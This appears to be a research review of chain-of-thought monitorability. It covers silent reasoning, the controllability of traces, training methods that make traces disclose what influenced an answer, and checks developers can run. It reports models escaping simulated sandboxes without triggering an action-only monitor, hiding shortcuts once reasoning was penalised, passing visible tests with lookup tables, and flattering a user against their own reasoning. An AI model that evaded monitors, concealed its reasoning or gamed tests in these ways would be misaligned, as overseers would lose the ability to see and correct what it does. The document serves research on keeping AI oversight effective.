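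Other features of a trace remain informative. A model can hardly produce the right intermediate results of a long calculation without doing the calculation, whereas it can learn to write "let me check" on any problem. This is the main reason to keep reading traces. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitoring is worth investing in even though it will miss some misbehaviour. They also warn that it may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

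The argument covers only work a model can't do without writing it out. In the diagnosis task of Bürger and colleagues, the model could take the patient's sex into account without mentioning it.

### How much models can do without writing

Models are doing more silent work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

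The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI had models solve mathematics problems without written working, and rated each problem by how long it would take a strong competition student. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got past about 6 minutes. Astra doesn't need the trace to solve problems below the 40-minute level, so a monitor can't assume that the trace contains the work.

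Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out without being told to.

Monitoring a model's actions alone can't fully replace reading its reasoning. In the most weakly protected of AISI's simulated sandboxes, where the monitor had access to actions but not reasoning, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees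 no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

Training data may contribute to the trend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two stand-ins for monitorability, both of which OpenAI calls imperfect: what a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it follows instructions about what its reasoning should contain (controllability). Both RL and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. Distilled worked examples are generated by a model, so training on them might also increase it.

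### What 240 examples changed

Controllability matters for monitoring because a model with a lot of control over its chain of thought might be able to leave out whatever the monitor is looking for. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of tests for controllability, and found that reasoning models did badly on them.

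A month later, Nishimura-Gasparian tested how easily SFT could change this by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on worked examples whose reasoning followed an instruction about its form, such as writing in capitals or in French. The main results come from just 240 examples per model, or about 100,000 to 300,000 tokens. Average compliance rose from 2.9% to 8.8% on CoT-Control, whose instructions are mostly different from those in the training examples.

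Capital letters came up in both the training and the test instructions. Without that overlap, the average gain drops from 5.9 points to 5.0, so most of the gain carried over to new instructions. The largest gains were on instructions to write in a given letter case, avoid certain words or add given sentences. Compliance fell on two instructions, to ignore the question and to stay under a word limit. The GPT-OSS models gained more than the Qwen models.

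The fine-tuned models still failed to follow instructions about the form of their reasoning more than nine times in ten, and a model that follows such an instruction may not reason well. When asked to put "meow" between its words, the fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B did so but stopped reasoning coherently. Nishimura-Gasparian thinks the training brought out an ability the models already had, since so few examples are unlikely to teach a new one. Nishimura-Gasparian hasn't shown that the reasoning traces became harder to monitor.

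Models often comment in their traces on the instructions in their prompts. The training examples contained no such comments, and as a side effect the models generally made fewer of them after training. These comments give a monitor direct evidence that something in the prompt is shaping the trace. Developers who tidy their training solutions for readability could unintentionally make these comments rarer, though nobody has measured this.

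Controllability can also rise without anyone aiming for it. It rose from 2.6% in GPT-5 to 6.0% in GPT-5.1 and 15.4% in GPT-5.2, and according to Nishimura-Gasparian, OpenAI seems unsure why. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model, but that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

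### Rewarding traces that predict behaviour

If training can make traces less informative, it might also make them more informative. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) tried to teach models to disclose what influenced their answers.

Suppose the pencil problem offers 31 and 41 as options, and the prompt includes a remark that a professor favours 41. The model answers the question once with the remark and once without it. A second model, the simulator, reads the trace and answer from the version with the remark and predicts the model's answer without it. If the remark changed the answer from 31 to 41, a trace that credits the professor should lead the simulator to predict 31. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its trace to state the professor's influence, trying up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly.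 Training then makes the successful traces more likely and the failed ones less likely, which discourages the model from leaving the professor's influence out of its trace but not from deferring to the professor.

A model could game a simple count of admissions by always crediting the professor. Hase and Potts therefore used a score that also punishes false admissions:

G-mean = √(recall · specificity)

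Recall is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it does not flag. A model that named the professor as an influence on every answer would have a specificity near 0, and so a score near 0.

gpt-oss-120b was trained separately on four sets of questions, using six kinds of cue. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the monitor's recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Across the four sets, the G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points. A monitor given only the answers did no better than before, so the improvement came from the traces. Accuracy typically changed by no more than one or two points.

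Rewriting the traces worked better than RL alone, in which the model had to find a good trace by chance. Rewriting raised the G-mean to 78% in two hours, while RL took more than ten. On cues that the model hadn't seen in training, rewriting reached 81% and RL levelled off at about 67%. RL also lengthened the average trace from 137 words to 187, while with rewriting it was 133. So a trace can be informative without being longer, which agrees with the finding that moderately shortened traces can stay monitorable.

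Verbalization fine-tuning, an earlier method by Turpin and colleagues, also trains on rewritten traces, but only those in which the monitor had missed an influence. In a direct comparison, it raised the G-mean by 5 points, compared with 27 for the newer method. So adding admissions to worked examples may not be enough. The model may also need examples in which it correctly makes no admission, or training against its failed traces.

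The method largely failed on cues against an answer, such as a stray code comment marking one option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one. The two kinds changed the model's answer about equally often (22% and 18% of the time), so the failure isn't due to weak cues. Hase and Potts suspect the failure reflects language models' trouble with negation.

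Gains were also small, about 2 points, when the simulator had to predict answers to related questions rather than to the same question without a cue. In two of the four sets, that gain came from more predictable answers, not better traces. Training on one kind of prediction didn't help with the other.

The admissions are also a layout learned in training. In one example, a user asks whether eating a husband's last donut was wrong and suggests that it wasn't. The trained model argues that it was wrong, then writes that it will adjust its response to the user's perspective, and answers that it wasn't. Because training compared each trace with what the model did, this kind of admission carries information that "let me check" in an ordinary worked example may not. But the G-mean measures only prediction, so the result doesn't show that the answer depends on the trace.

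In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded traces for carrying information about the model's own output and did not use the simulator. They tested this on three models whose traces had become less monitorable after compression, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three, so at least some of the loss is reversible.

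### Making the answer pass through the trace

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, targeted the dependence itself. One of their conditions for a faithful trace is that, once the trace is known, the question adds almost nothing about the answer. In the notation for worked examples, this means

P(a | q, r) ≈ P(a | r)

A model that takes its answer straight from the question does the reverse.

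Their method changes the weight updates in RL, not in SFT. The model writes its responses as usual, with the question in context. During the update, one version blocks the answer's tokens from drawing directly on the question's tokens, so the model learns to get the answer from the trace. Another version, CoT Gradient, leaves the computation unchanged but lets only the trace's tokens contribute directly to the weight changes.

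The researchers first tried this on arithmetic questions that each came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary RL, Gemma3-1B increasingly followed the guess, even when it was wrong, and rarely mentioned it. All four versions of the method made the model mention the guess more often, and CoT Gradient also made the model more accurate when the guess was wrong.

In a programming task, Gemma3-4B was rewarded for passing tests it could see. Under every method, it learned to write lookup tables of the expected outputs instead of repairing the code. It passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Its traces almost never contained the lookup table under ordinary RL, but they contained it much more often with three of the four versions, so a monitor could see the cheating.

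The effect also appeared with hints that were absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics problems and added wrong hints only at test time. The model followed these hints about equally often with CoT Gradient and with ordinary RL. The share of hints disclosed in its traces kept falling as ordinary RL continued, but was about 90% with CoT Gradient by the looser of two measures.

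When a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Surprisingly, hiding the trace changed Qwen3-8B's answers less, as if the more open model depended less on what it wrote. Jia and colleagues conclude that this removal measure is unreliable. But it may have been right about dependence, since Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that dependence and disclosure don't always go together. Either way, a developer can't use a removal test in place of a test for disclosure.

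A similar change to SFT would compute the loss on the answer line of a worked example with the question hidden. This should work for the pencil problem, because the last step already contains 31. It would work less well for multiple-choice questions, where the solution may refer to an option whose text appears only in the question. No one has tested either case yet.

### Penalizing what the trace admits

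*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Unlike in SFT, the pressure came from scoring what the model wrote rather than from giving it worked examples to copy.

Cheng quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which describes a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solutions with signs of a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused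 the change.

If the 26% is a fair measure of the growth in shortcuts, most of the 61% reflects a change in wording rather than a fall in the number of shortcuts the model disclosed. On that assumption, disclosed shortcuts fell by only about a tenth (1.26 × 63.6 / 88.8 ≈ 0.90), while silent ones became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

Hase and Potts's training and this penalty both score the model's trace, but the easiest way to satisfy each is different. In Hase and Potts's training, the model earns credit from the simulator by revealing in its trace what influenced the answer. The model can avoid a penalty on mentions of shortcuts by not mentioning them, which is easier than solving the problem properly.

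Filtering worked examples could create the same problem in SFT. Suppose a developer discards every solution whose reasoning mentions a shortcut. At the starting rate in Google's run, about 11 of every 100 solutions with shortcuts would not mention them in their reasoning, and the filter would keep only those. Checking the solutions themselves, for example by running programs on hidden tests, would avoid this. This is an inference from the RL result, and no one has trained a model on data filtered in both ways.

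### Checks on the data and the model

Several of the measurements in these experiments could serve as routine checks, but researchers have rarely tried them as safeguards that a developer relies on.

| Check | What researchers have tested | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the answer-first rate in a sample of each teacher's solutions | It predicted students' loss of accuracy in mathematics | That it predicts rationalizing |
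| Compare the solutions before and after editing, looking for lost remarks about hints, instructions and doubts | Models commented less on instructions after training on examples without such comments | That restoring the remarks makes traces easier to monitor |
| Filter on what a solution does, not on what its reasoning admits | A penalty on reasoning increased silent shortcuts in one run at Google | That filtering worked examples has the same effect |
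| Measure controllability before and after fine-tuning | 240 examples raised it in four models | That the rise makes monitoring fail |
| Ask for the answer before the trace and after each step, and plant errors in the trace | These tests revealed differences between models and between tasks | That a good result carries over to other tasks |
| Plant hints for and against an answer, and see whether a monitor does better with the trace than without it | Both kinds of hint and both kinds of monitor | That hints represent realistic misconduct |
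| Repeat the tests after RL | In chess, a large difference between models appeared only after RL | That the same happens with other worked examples |

The hint test has the broadest evidence. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Training method and model family predicted this share better than size did, so a developer can't assume that a large model will acknowledge what influenced its answers.

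The models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. They acknowledged a user's or expert's opinion in 53.9% of cases, but hints that relied on consistency in only 35.5%. The reply to the user is also a poor substitute for the reasoning trace. By a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of replies.

The choice of judge can also change the result. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart, so a developer should use the same judge before and after fine-tuning. The developer also shouldn't tell the model during the test that a monitor is reading its reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote much less reasoning when told about a monitor.

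Even a clear change after fine-tuning doesn't show that the layout caused it. To test that, the developer would have to prepare matched sets of solutions like those of Lee and colleagues, train a model on each set, and run the hint and planted-error tests on each model.
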